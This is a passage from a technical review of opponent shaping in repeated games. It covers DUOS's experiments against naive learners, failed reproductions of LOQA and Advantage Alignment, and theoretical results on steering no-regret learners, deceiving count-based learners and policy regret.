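The clearest evidence that DUOS influences how its opponent learns, which a high score alone does not show, comes from its games against the naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players cooperated in about half the rounds at first. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%.

Lee and colleagues then replayed these lifetimes with the naive learner starting from the same policy as before. The only change was that DUOS used its final policy from the original lifetime in every episode, without updating it.

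| | DUOS updates its policy | DUOS's final policy from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation, last episode | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's reward per round, last episode | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's reward per round, whole lifetime | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Naive learner's reward per round, whole lifetime | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The final policy mostly defects, so a learner that faces it from the start learns to defect too. The cooperation must therefore come from the policies DUOS used earlier and how it moved between them. As with M-FOS, the shaping was exploitative. The naive learner earned 0.90 points per round, less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

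This learner's gradient steps were 2.5 times as large as the largest in training, so the rule did not depend on an exact match in step size. But the learner used the same kind of update as the learners in training, and it received DUOS's exact policy after every episode.

The test does not show how closely DUOS responds to the individual learner it faces. It might react to each change in that learner's behaviour, or follow much the same sequence of policies against any naive learner. Researchers could distinguish the two by replaying a recorded sequence of DUOS's policies to a learner with a different starting point.

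### Self-play and untrained games

DUOS behaves differently towards copies of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% by the end. Agents from separate training runs showed a similar pattern. Averaged over the four games that are not purely competitive, DUOS had a rescaled self-play score of 0.971, and Reciprocator had the next highest at 0.595.

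The training objective directly encourages cooperation in self-play. When DUOS practised against a copy of itself, the program credited each agent with the average of the two agents' returns. Lee and colleagues point out that this average has the same expected value as one player's own return when the game is symmetric and both players use the same rule. The average is therefore a reasonable objective for a rule that will meet copies of itself, but cooperation in self-play is not evidence that DUOS would cooperate with an unrelated agent.

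M-FOS scored slightly higher than DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma after its own self-play training. M-FOS cooperated almost fully from the first episode, while a version of DUOS trained only in self-play took nine or ten episodes to do so. M-FOS had the advantage of seeing both players' policies and setting its own directly, and it had trained on about 11 times as many self-play lifetimes.

Lee and colleagues ran DUOS in Chicken and Stag Hunt with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. They could reuse the rule because the meta-network takes the payoff matrix as an input and all three games have two players and two actions. They also trained rules specifically for Chicken and Stag Hunt and compared them in tournaments without Shaper.

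| Game | Measure | Prisoner's dilemma rule | Rule trained on the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Reward per round | 1.81 | 2.11 |
| Chicken | Rank of six | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken | Exploitability | 0.020 | 0.885 |
| Stag Hunt | Reward per round | 3.42 | 3.67 |
| Stag Hunt | Rank of six | 4 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | Exploitability | 0.035 | 0.022 |

Exploitability measures how much more a newly trained exploiter earns against a rule than a standard reference strategy does. In Chicken, the specially trained rule earned more because it avoided crashes by giving way to drivers who went straight. But giving way also benefited those drivers. M-FOS's score rose from 1.60 to 2.31, and the rule's own rank fell. The prisoner's dilemma rule did not give way and often crashed, earning only 0.11 per round against M-FOS.

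### Limits of the learned rule

In the Coin Game, DUOS did not learn to shape its opponent. The game has too many situations to adjust one by one, so Lee and colleagues used a different version of the rule. It sorts play into nine categories by which coin each player last took, and gives each category a multiplier between −1 and 1. The multiplier scales an ordinary policy gradient step, and a negative value reverses it.

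After training, every multiplier was between 0.99 and 1.00, so the rule had become ordinary policy gradient learning. DUOS finished third of five, behind Shaper and M-FOS. It beat the naive learner, but that learner used a different algorithm and settings, so the result is not evidence of shaping. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the form of the rule, which can only rescale or reverse a step an ordinary learner would take.

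Except in the two transfer tests, each rule was trained on the same game it was used in. Matching pennies required separate rules for the player who wants the coins to match and the player who wants them to differ. No experiment tested a single rule trained on many games, which is what a player would need if it did not know the game in advance.

Practice against exploiters helped mainly in matching pennies, where it reduced exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144 points per round and DUOS went from winning three of six pairings to winning all six. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability fell from 0.106 to 0.078, a drop within the margin of error, and the tournament score hardly changed. The exploitability figures come from exploiters that can see DUOS's policy, which most real opponents could not. A better-trained exploiter might still find larger weaknesses.

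### The failed reproductions of LOQA and Advantage Alignment

Lee and colleagues set a pass mark for each competing method before running their checks. To pass, LOQA had to learn its published prisoner's dilemma policy in at least two of three training runs. It did so in one run with the settings in the paper and in none with those in the released code.

Three runs are too few to establish how often LOQA works, since a method that succeeded in half its runs would fail this test half the time. Aghajohari and colleagues also report the number of training iterations inconsistently, giving 4,500 in the text and 7,000 in the caption of the figure that shows the policy. The check shows that the published settings do not reliably produce the published result, but it does not show that LOQA can't work.

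Advantage Alignment failed more clearly, with no successes in six runs. The released code did not include the prisoner's dilemma experiment, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on LOQA's code. Duque and colleagues had reported a policy close to tit-for-tat, averaged over ten runs, but did not give the payoffs they used, which matter because the right strength for the alignment term depends on their scale. Lee and colleagues tried LOLA's payoffs and the same payoffs with 1.5 added to each, which changes their level but not their scale.

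Other implementation details could also matter. Duque and colleagues argue in their climate study that errors in the critic cause part of the method's early tendency to cooperate. If so, a version rebuilt with a different critic might lose some of that tendency.

Piche and colleagues, a team that includes several of the method's inventors, provide separate evidence that it can work. In their language-model experiments, seven of eight prisoner's dilemma runs were stable. They divided the payoffs by 5 and chose the strength of the alignment term separately for each game. If the rebuilt version had been equally reliable, six failures in a row would have been extremely unlikely, so a difference in settings or implementation explains them better than bad luck does.

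Both failures concern only the prisoner's dilemma and do not test the two methods' results in the Coin Game or larger games. Because of these failures, the tournaments also do not compare DUOS with either method.

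## Steering a learner whose payoffs or learning rule are unknown

DUOS and the other meta-trained methods learn about opponents in practice play, but a player that cannot practise has to learn about its opponent during the scored game. A branch of game theory studies how well it can do this, mostly in games where both players choose a new mix of actions in every round. Papers in this field call the shaper the "optimizer" and the opponent the "learner". Many assume only that the learner has low regret, not that it follows a particular update rule.

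### Regret and the Stackelberg value

The opponent's regret after T rounds is the total its best fixed action would have earned against the same moves by the shaper, minus the total it earned. A no-regret learner's average regret per round tends to zero as T grows, whatever the shaper does. Multiplicative weights is a standard no-regret algorithm that gives more probability to actions with higher past payoffs.

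The game below is from *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025), with the paper's small constant set to 0.1. Each cell gives the shaper's payoff, then the opponent's.

| Matching game | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper plays top | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shaper plays bottom | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 |

Suppose the opponent earns 1 in each round where it plays left against top or right against bottom, and 0 otherwise. The shaper plays top in 60 of 100 rounds and bottom in the other 40. If the opponent always plays right, it earns 40. It would have earned 60 by always playing left, so its regret is 20.

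The Stackelberg value is the most the shaper can earn per round by committing to one mixed strategy to which the opponent best-responds. If the shaper plays top with probability p, the opponent prefers left when p is above one half, and the shaper then earns 1 − p. At one half the opponent is indifferent, but the definition settles ties in the shaper's favour, so the opponent plays left and the Stackelberg value is 0.5. If the shaper always played bottom, the opponent would play right and the shaper would earn only 0.1.

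The shaper's Stackelberg regret is T times the Stackelberg value, minus what the shaper earned. In the 100 rounds above, the shaper earned 4 points instead of 50, so its regret was 46.

### Steering when the payoffs are known

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a shaper that knows both players' payoffs can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The theorem requires that the opponent have no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

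The shaper gives up a little payoff to break the tie. In the matching game it can play top 55% of the time, which makes left better than right by 0.1 per round for the opponent. Each time the opponent plays right, its regret rises by 0.1 on average. If the opponent's regret is at most 100 over 10,000 rounds, it can play right at most 1,000 times, and the shaper earns at least 4,095 of the 5,000 points that the Stackelberg value would give. With a smaller gap between left and right, the shaper gives up less payoff per round but constrains the opponent less. If the shaper played top 50.5% of the time, the opponent could play right in all 10,000 rounds without exceeding a regret of 100.

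In some cases, the Stackelberg value is also roughly the most the shaper can earn per round. Deng and colleagues proved that the shaper cannot earn noticeably more in constant-sum games or against a no-regret learner with only two actions. The same limit applies against no-swap-regret learners, which meet a stricter standard: they would have gained almost nothing by consistently replacing one action with another, for example by playing right every time they had played left.

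Ordinary no-regret learners with three or more actions can do worse for themselves. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, give this example:

| | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value here is 1. If the players alternate between bottom with the second column and top with the third, the shaper averages 2 and the opponent averages 0.5. No fixed column would have earned the opponent more than 0.5, so it has no regret, even though the third column always gives it a payoff of 0. Brown and colleagues show that some no-regret algorithm will follow this pattern.

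Many common algorithms would not accept it. Multiplicative weights, for example, is "mean-based", which means it rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well below the best action's. The third column always falls behind in this way. But Deng and colleagues found that in other games a shaper can get more than the Stackelberg value against every mean-based learner.

The Stackelberg value is also guaranteed only when there is a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the shaper earns strictly less than this value.

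These results do not transfer directly to the reciprocal strategies that LOLA and its successors learn. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the opponent's best response to every move, so the Stackelberg value is the payoff for mutual defection. For the same reason, a no-regret learner that picks a move each round must defect almost always. Regret compares the learner's moves with alternatives while holding the shaper's moves fixed, so it does not account for the possibility that cooperating would have changed them. The theory can cover reciprocity only if each "action" is a policy for a whole episode, such as tit-for-tat. Even without randomisation, there are 32 such policies with one round of memory, so the number of actions becomes important.

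### Two games the shaper cannot tell apart

Zhang and colleagues proved that a shaper that does not know the opponent's payoffs cannot reach the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner, even if it knows that the payoffs are one of two candidates. Their proof uses two games in which the shaper's own payoffs are identical. For every strategy the shaper might use, some no-regret learner makes the shaper's Stackelberg regret grow in proportion to T in at least one of the two games.

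One game of the pair is the matching game. In the other, right is always better for the opponent:

| Always-right game | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper plays top | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| Shaper plays bottom | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 |

The shaper's best commitment here is to play bottom, and the Stackelberg value is 0.1. The proof fixes a strategy for the shaper and constructs an opponent to defeat it:

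1. In the always-right game, the opponent plays right in every round. The shaper can average close to 0.1 only by playing bottom almost all the time. A strategy that does anything else has already failed in this game.
2. In the matching game, the opponent also plays right in every round. The shaper sees the same moves and receives the same payoffs as before, so its strategy again plays bottom almost all the time.
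3. Right is the best response to bottom, so the opponent has almost no regret. The shaper earns about 0.1 per round instead of 0.5, which costs it about 4,000 points over 10,000 rounds.
4. This opponent would have high regret against a different shaper that mostly played top. It therefore keeps a tally of how much the shaper has lost by playing top, and switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm if the tally passes a threshold. The threshold grows more slowly than T, which keeps the opponent's regret low against every shaper. It is also high enough that the strategy from step 1 rarely reaches it.

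The shaper might try to identify the game by playing top for a while and watching for a reaction, but the opponent ignores any test that stays below its threshold. A test that took up a fixed share of the game could force a reaction, but the shaper would lose 0.1 per round in the always-right game, and that loss also grows in proportion to T.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the obstacle is learning which game is being played, since a shaper that knew this could steer the opponent in either game. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) states that all no-regret algorithms can be led to the Stackelberg outcome. The two results are compatible because the second requires the leader to know which strategy to commit to.

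The opponent can also gain by being stubborn. In the matching game, it earns nearly 1 per round by always playing right, compared with 0.5 at the shaper's Stackelberg outcome.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst case over all no-regret learners. The opponent it uses is tailored to a single strategy and sets its threshold from a bound on that strategy's losses. An ordinary algorithm such as multiplicative weights would start shifting towards left in the matching game soon after the shaper began to play top, and so reveal which game it was playing.

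The theorem also applies to only one benchmark. The shaper in the proof still earns 0.1 per round, which is what it gets in a Nash equilibrium of the matching game, and it has almost no ordinary regret, because bottom gives it a higher payoff than top whatever the opponent does. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out guaranteeing a payoff below that benchmark, or shaping opponents successfully in particular games.

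The proof requires the opponent's regret to be low only at the end of the game, which lets the opponent ignore an early test. An "anytime" no-regret learner, by contrast, has low regret after any number of rounds. Suppose its regret after t rounds is at most √t, and the shaper opens with 1,000 rounds of top. In the matching game, the opponent must play left at least 968 times to keep its regret below 32. In the always-right game, it can play left at most 316 times. The shaper can therefore tell the games apart, and in the always-right game it loses 100 points to the test, regardless of how long the game lasts.

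### Exploring first and then committing

A shaper needs to know which action the opponent prefers against each of the shaper's mixed strategies, but not the opponent's exact payoffs. In the matching game, it needs to know that the opponent switches from right to left when the probability of top rises above one half. Multiplying all the opponent's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change these preferences, and neither does adding the same amount to all the opponent's payoffs in a single row.

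Zhang and colleagues proved that a shaper can explore first and then commit to one strategy for the rest of the game. It chooses a strategy slightly inside the estimated region, so that neither a small error nor a tie leads the opponent to the wrong action. If the opponent's regret is at most f(T) and the estimate's error is of order g(T)/T, the Stackelberg regret after committing is of order

√(T · f(T)) + g(T)

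With f(T) = √T, the first term is T^(3/4). If the hidden constants were 1, that would be about 18% of T in a game of 1,000 rounds and 3% in a game of a million. Exploration adds to this, so the total grows more slowly than T only if the number of exploration rounds does too.

Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of opponent for which this exploration works. The first has two actions and uses an ascent algorithm, so each change in its strategy would have raised its payoff against the shaper's last move. If the shaper plays top with probability 0.75 and the opponent's probability of left rises, the switching point must be below 0.75. The shaper can then test a lower probability, and each further test halves the range. Ten tests narrow the range to less than 0.001. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a similar search works when the opponent has more than two actions.

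This search is fast because the shaper sees the opponent's probabilities in every round. A player that saw only actions would need about 5,000 of them before a change and another 5,000 after it to tell with reasonable confidence that a probability had moved from 50% to 52%.

The other kind of opponent uses mirror ascent, a family of gradient methods that includes multiplicative weights. The shaper must know the opponent's step size and its regulariser, the function that measures how far a strategy has moved. The shaper plays each of its own actions in turn and infers the opponent's payoffs from the response.

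Under multiplicative weights, each update changes the opponent's log-odds of left over right by the step size times the difference in their payoffs. If the step size is 0.1 and the opponent's probability of left rises from 50% to 52.5% after the shaper plays top, the log-odds have risen by 0.1, so left's payoff against top must be 1 higher than right's. If the log-odds fall by 0.1 after the shaper plays bottom, right's payoff against bottom must be 1 higher than left's. The opponent's preference therefore switches where the shaper plays top with probability one half.

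Here the shaper infers the opponent's payoffs from an assumed step size and an observed move. LOLA also assumes a step size, but takes the payoffs as known and uses both to predict the opponent's next move.

The theorem assumes that the step size is known, but an error need not matter in this example. A shaper that believed the step size was 0.2 would infer differences of 0.5 in both rows and still find the correct switching point. An unnoticed change in step size does more harm. If the opponent halved its step between the two tests, the shaper would infer differences of 1 and 0.5 and place the switching point at one third. It might then play top 34% of the time, expecting the opponent to play left, but the opponent would play right and the shaper would earn 0.066 per round.

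Noise also slows the exploration, whether it is part of the game or the opponent adds it to hide its payoffs. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of tests needed per row. By this formula, estimating the payoffs of a two-by-two game of 1,000 rounds to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 10 tests per row if the noise has a scale of 0.1. If the noise is as large as the payoffs, it takes about 1,015 tests per row, which is more than the number of rounds in the game.

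### How long learning can take

Brown and colleagues studied how long it takes to learn a nearly optimal Stackelberg strategy from play. Their shaper repeats a mixed strategy until the opponent settles on its best response, then tries another. The method applies to games in which each of the opponent's possible best responses is optimal over more than a tiny region of the shaper's strategies, since random tests could miss a tiny region.

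The number of rounds the shaper needs depends on how quickly the opponent forgets past play. A learner with low adaptive regret, such as online gradient descent, does well over every sufficiently long window of rounds, so it soon responds to a new strategy. The shaper then needs a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game and the desired accuracy. An anytime no-regret learner may not respond until the new strategy has outweighed the entire history, so the number of rounds can be exponential in the number of strategies the shaper tests.

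Brown and colleagues also constructed games in which the shaper cannot avoid this exponential time against one mean-based learner. The shaper has M actions and must find out how the opponent responds to each. For every pair of the shaper's actions, the opponent also has a "safety" action, which gives it a payoff of 2/3 when the shaper plays either action in the pair. The correct specific response gives it a payoff of 1.

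Suppose the shaper has played one action 100 times and now tests another. The safety action for that pair stays ahead until the new action has been played about 200 times. The third action needs about 400 rounds and the tenth about 51,200, which brings the total for all ten to about 102,300. The proof allows for some slack, and its bound is that the number of rounds grows at least as fast as (3/2)^M, where M is the number of actions. Ignoring constants, with 18 actions this bound exceeds 1,000 rounds, the length of a matrix-game lifetime in the tournaments of Lee and colleagues.

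In the same games, the shaper needs only polynomial time against any no-swap-regret learner. Such a learner adds to its swap regret each time it plays a safety action instead of the better specific response, so it must soon stop playing safety actions.

*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) gives the shaper a more modest goal against mean-based learners, which is to find a strategy that no small change would improve much. Small changes take fewer rounds to test because they require little change in the average history. If the shaper has played top in 10% of the first 1,000 rounds, it needs at least 800 more rounds to raise that average to 50%, but only 12 to raise it to 11%.

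Under some conditions on the geometry of the game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of actions but exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. They proved that the exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable against fictitious play, which always best-responds to the average of the shaper's past moves. In their hard games, the shaper has to move this average through a chain of about 1/ε regions, and each step takes longer than the last because the history keeps growing. A local optimum can also give the shaper a lower payoff than the global one, though not in security games, where a defender allocates guards among targets.

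### Using a simulator or a guess about the payoffs

A good simulator of the opponent can reduce the number of interactions the shaper needs from exponential to polynomial, counting those with both the simulator and the real opponent. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for simulators that are themselves anytime no-regret learners and lead to nearly the right Stackelberg strategy. The shaper still needs some assurance that the simulator is accurate.

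A guess about the learner's payoffs is harder to use safely. Ideally, a shaper would earn close to the Stackelberg value if the guess was nearly right and have no regret if it was wrong. Handina and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee both in every game against every no-regret learner.

Both guarantees are possible in two-by-two games if the opponent has low regret over short windows. The shaper tests strategies slightly to either side of the predicted switching point and checks that the opponent responds differently to each. In larger games, confirming the prediction can take a number of rounds proportional to the product of the window length and both players' action counts. With 50-round windows and ten actions per player, that is about 5,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. In some games, checking a prediction is therefore no easier than finding the strategy without it.

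### Deceiving an opponent that counts past moves

In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study what they call "count-based" learners, whose next move depends only on how often the shaper has played each action. The main example is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the same rule as fictitious play. An ERM learner plays whatever would have earned it the most against the shaper's past moves.

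The game below shows how a shaper can exploit ERM. The opponent chooses the leftmost column in a tie.

| | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0.0001 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0.0001 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because the opponent can pick the third column whenever the shaper mixes evenly. If the shaper instead alternates, starting with bottom, it earns about 0.5 per round over a few thousand rounds or fewer. After each bottom, the opponent expects bottom again and plays the second column, so the shaper plays top and earns 1. The counts are then even, so the opponent plays the third column, and the shaper plays bottom again.

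Ahmadi and colleagues also consider a shaper that does not know the opponent's learning rule but has a finite list of candidates, each of which uses only counts from the last m rounds. Opponents with the same rule but different payoffs can be listed as separate candidates, so the list can cover uncertainty about payoffs too.

For each candidate, the shaper computes a sequence of 2m moves. The first m set up the opponent's memory, and the last m earn as much as possible from it. The shaper then treats the sequences like slot machines with unknown payouts. It tries each of them and gradually concentrates on those that pay best. It earns at least half of the best possible total, minus an error of order

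√(F · m · T) + m

where F is the number of candidates. The factor of one half arises because the shaper spends half its time on set-up.

The guarantee assumes that the shaper's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the shaper has a "blank" action, which gives both players a payoff of zero. Playing the blank action m times returns the opponent to its opening behaviour. The prisoner's dilemma has no such action.

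In short games, the error cancels most of the guarantee. With ten candidates, a memory of five rounds and a best possible average of 0.5, and assuming the hidden constant is 1, half the best total over 1,000 rounds is 250 and the error is about 229. Over 100,000 rounds, the figures are 25,000 and about 2,241.

### Computational limits with full knowledge

Even a shaper that knows the payoffs and the learning rule may be unable to compute its best plan. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal sequence against ERM is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a constant factor of the best total, or within T^α of it for any fixed α between 0 and 1.

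This hardness comes from games with many actions. Ahmadi and colleagues also give an exact method that stores the best total for every possible combination of action counts. Over 1,000 rounds, it takes about 8 million steps with two actions per player, which is easy for a computer, but about 10³³ steps with ten actions each.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the limit to mean-based learners in general, including multiplicative weights with suitable step sizes. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method falls short of the best sequence by at least a fixed amount per round in some general-sum games, even if the shaper can mix its actions.

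In zero-sum games, by contrast, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis found that planning against a no-regret learner is easy. If the shaper best-responds to the opponent's current probabilities in every round, its total payoff falls short of the best possible by at most the opponent's regret. This does not contradict the hardness result for ERM, because ERM is not a no-regret learner. In the deception example, ERM loses about 0.5 per round, while always playing the third column would have lost nothing.

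## One lifetime against an unknown opponent: what a learning rule can guarantee

The explore-then-commit methods of the previous section use a limited number of rounds to learn about the opponent. They work because testing the opponent doesn't change how it responds later. In a single lifetime with no resets, a test move can change an opponent permanently, so even a player that knows all the payoffs can lose heavily.

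### A first move that cannot be undone

Take the prisoner's dilemma with the DUOS payoffs: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector while the cooperator gets 0. The player knows that it faces one of two opponents, both of which cooperate in round one:

- The grim opponent cooperates until the player first defects, then defects for ever.
- The contrary opponent cooperates for ever if the player's first move was to defect, and otherwise defects for ever.

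The table gives the most the player can earn per round in the long run after each first move.

| First move | Grim opponent | Contrary opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 1 | 5 |

The opponent's move in round two reveals which of them the player has met, but nothing the player does from then on can make up for a wrong first move. If the player cooperates first with probability p, its expected shortfall from the best possible average is 2(1 − p) per round against the grim opponent and 4p against the contrary one. The larger of these is smallest at p = 1/3, where both equal 4/3, or about 1,333 points over 1,000 rounds.

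A player with a prior could at least choose sensibly, cooperating first if it thinks the grim opponent is more than two-thirds likely. Agents such as COALA-PG get such a prior from their training pool, but a prior only improves the average result and gives no protection if the player meets the less likely opponent.

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives a similar example in which the partner is willing to cooperate. The player earns 2 per round for matching the partner's convention, 0 for failing to match it, and 1 if the partner takes a safe third action. Each of two possible partners keeps to its own convention, but switches permanently to the safe action if the player ever departs from it. The player could earn 2 against either partner, but no strategy can guarantee more than 1.5 against both. Loftin and Oliehoek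 think it reasonable to imagine an agent falling back on a safe strategy when its partner's early moves surprise it, though permanent punishment may seem unrealistic between partners.

### Policy regret

Ordinary regret does not measure these losses, because it holds the opponent's moves fixed. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed policy regret, which is the total the player would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, with the opponent reacting to that action throughout, minus its actual total.

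The two measures can rank the same play in opposite ways. The table shows 1,000 rounds of the example.

| Opponent | Player's moves | Points | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | Always cooperates | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Grim | Always defects | 1,004 | 0 | 1,996 |
| Contrary | Cooperates once, then defects | 1,002 | 2 | 3,998 |
| Contrary | Always defects | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

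An algorithm can even achieve low ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. If an action always provokes the opponent into causing the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the player does, an algorithm that keeps repeating that action has almost no regret. As Arora and colleagues put it, such an algorithm has learned nothing about choosing good actions.

They also prove that no learning rule can keep policy regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds, T, against every possible opponent. With losses between 0 and 1, the proof constructs an opponent as follows:

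1. Choose an action that the player might take in round one, and let p be its probability.
2. In round one, the opponent causes no loss.
3. From round two onwards, it causes a loss of 1 in every round if the player's first move was the chosen action, and no loss otherwise.

The player expects to lose p(T − 1), whereas it would have lost nothing by playing any other action throughout. If there are two actions, the player must take one of them first with probability at least one half, so it expects to lose about half a point per round against some opponent of this kind, even though its ordinary regret is zero.

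### Opponents that forget

The proof needs an opponent that never forgets the first move. If the opponent's behaviour depends only on the player's last m moves, the player can recover a guarantee by changing its action less often. The method of Arora and colleagues divides the game into batches of τ rounds and repeats one action throughout each batch. An ordinary no-regret algorithm chooses each batch's action and receives only the batch's average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent reacts as if the player had always used that action, so at most m rounds per batch give misleading feedback.

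Let R(J) be the algorithm's bound on ordinary regret over J decisions. When τ is larger than m, the policy regret is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + T · m/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the second term but increase the first. With EXP3, a standard no-regret algorithm that uses only the payoffs it receives, the best batch length makes policy regret grow as T^(2/3). For two actions and an opponent that remembers one move, the formula gives a regret of about 430 over 1,000 rounds, or 43% of the largest possible loss. Over a million rounds, that share falls to about 4%.

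Tit-for-tat depends only on the other player's previous move, so this method can learn that steady cooperation yields more reward than steady defection. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the same idea to whole policies, assuming that the opponent's policy in each episode is a fixed function of the player's last m policies. A naive learner does not strictly satisfy this condition, because its parameters depend on every earlier gradient step.

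A different approach, which needs no fixed memory length, comes from de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. Their Strategic Experts Algorithm chooses between complete strategies, called experts, such as tit-for-tat or constant defection. It proceeds in phases:

1. In phase i, it picks an expert at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise it picks the expert with the highest average reward so far.
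2. It follows an expert for one round the first time it picks it, two rounds the second time, and so on.
3. It updates that expert's average using the rewards the expert actually earned.

The algorithm's long-run average payoff matches that of the best expert if the opponent is "flexible". An opponent is flexible if following an expert for s rounds, from any point in the game, gives an expected average payoff that approaches a fixed value as s grows, with an error that shrinks faster than s^(−1/4).

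Tit-for-tat is flexible because, whatever happened earlier, s rounds of cooperation against it earn an average payoff between 3 − 3/s and 3, and s rounds of defection earn an average between 1 and 1 + 4/s. The algorithm can therefore learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat, whereas a no-regret rule learns to defect. The grim opponent is not flexible, because the value of cooperating with it depends on whether the player has ever defected.

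The guarantee applies to the long run, and in a short game the algorithm explores very little. With two experts, 1,000 rounds contain at most 63 phases, of which fewer than five are exploratory on average. A later version, in *Combining expert advice in reactive environments* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2006), also depends on the player being able to recover from earlier actions. Arora and colleagues point out that its analysis assumes a player can learn the true value of any constant action by repeating it for long enough, starting at any point in the game.

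Many ordinary learners are not flexible either. Fictitious play, for example, responds more slowly to a new action the longer the game has lasted.

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore ask whether it is enough for the opponent to be forgiving. They call an opponent "open-ended" if committing permanently to an expert leads to the same long-run average whatever happened before. Fictitious play meets this condition in fully cooperative games when each expert is a fixed action.

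They prove that it is not enough. In a game with N actions, where the player earns 1 for matching its partner and 0 otherwise, every learning algorithm has some open-ended partner against which its average reward can fall short of the best fixed action's by at least an amount arbitrarily close to ½ · ((N − 2)/N)². This is about 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten. The partner keeps lengthening the time the player must stick to one action before the partner settles down, so the player never gets reliable evidence about any action's long-run value.

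An opponent that remembers only the previous round can still punish a defection forever if it remembers its own moves. If it cooperates only when both players cooperated in the previous round, it behaves like the grim opponent, because each of its defections causes the next. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the influence of the past to fade. With the last L rounds held fixed, changing earlier events may reduce an action's probability to no less than 1 − γ^(L+1) times its original value, where γ is less than 1.

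In return, their version of policy regret compares the player with strategies that react to history, as well as with constant actions. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure, although their ordinary regret grows in proportion to T.

The fading condition can be strict. One guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8 with two players, so an opponent that cooperates about half the time could vary its chance of cooperating only between roughly 47% and 53%, whatever the player did. Another algorithm allows stronger reactions, but it requires the opponent to always give every action some minimum probability and to change its strategy slowly. Its updates also use the opponent's policy from each round, which a player that sees only moves would have to estimate.

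### Rules that need only the player's own payoffs

A player that cannot rely on any of these conditions can stop trying to influence its opponent and use a no-regret rule. Multiplicative weights needs only the payoff each of the player's actions would have earned against the opponent's last move. EXP3 needs only the payoff the player received. It divides that payoff by the probability of the action taken and records zero for the other actions. For example, if an action with a 20% probability earns 3, EXP3 records 15 when the player takes it and zero when the player doesn't, which averages to 3.

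The formulas in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* bound average regret after 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma above at 0.26 for multiplicative weights and 0.49 for EXP3. Constant defection always earns at least 1 per round, so the two rules guarantee average payoffs of at least 0.74 and 0.51, respectively. A player can also include a no-regret rule among the experts in the Strategic Experts Algorithm. De Farias and Megiddo show that the algorithm then secures, in the long run, at least what the player can guarantee against any opponent, and can still try cooperative strategies. Those trials can still lead the opponent to punish the player permanently.

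An opponent can still shape a no-regret player. The next game, from the same review, has its small constant set to 0.1. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff, then the player's.

| | Player plays left | Player plays middle | Player plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the opponent is the one that commits, its Stackelberg value is 0. But suppose it plays up for 500 rounds and then down for 500, against a player that takes the action with the best total so far. Multiplicative weights behaves similarly to this player.

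The player chooses left until round 550, when left loses its early lead. It then chooses right for the last 450 rounds, because middle has not yet made up its early losses. The opponent earns 900 points, or 0.9 per round. The player earns about 0. No single action played throughout would have earned more, so the player has no regret, yet playing middle in the last 450 rounds would have earned it 450 points.

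A no-swap-regret rule avoids this by evaluating each action only on the rounds in which the player used it. As soon as the player starts to play right, the record for those rounds shows that middle would have been better.

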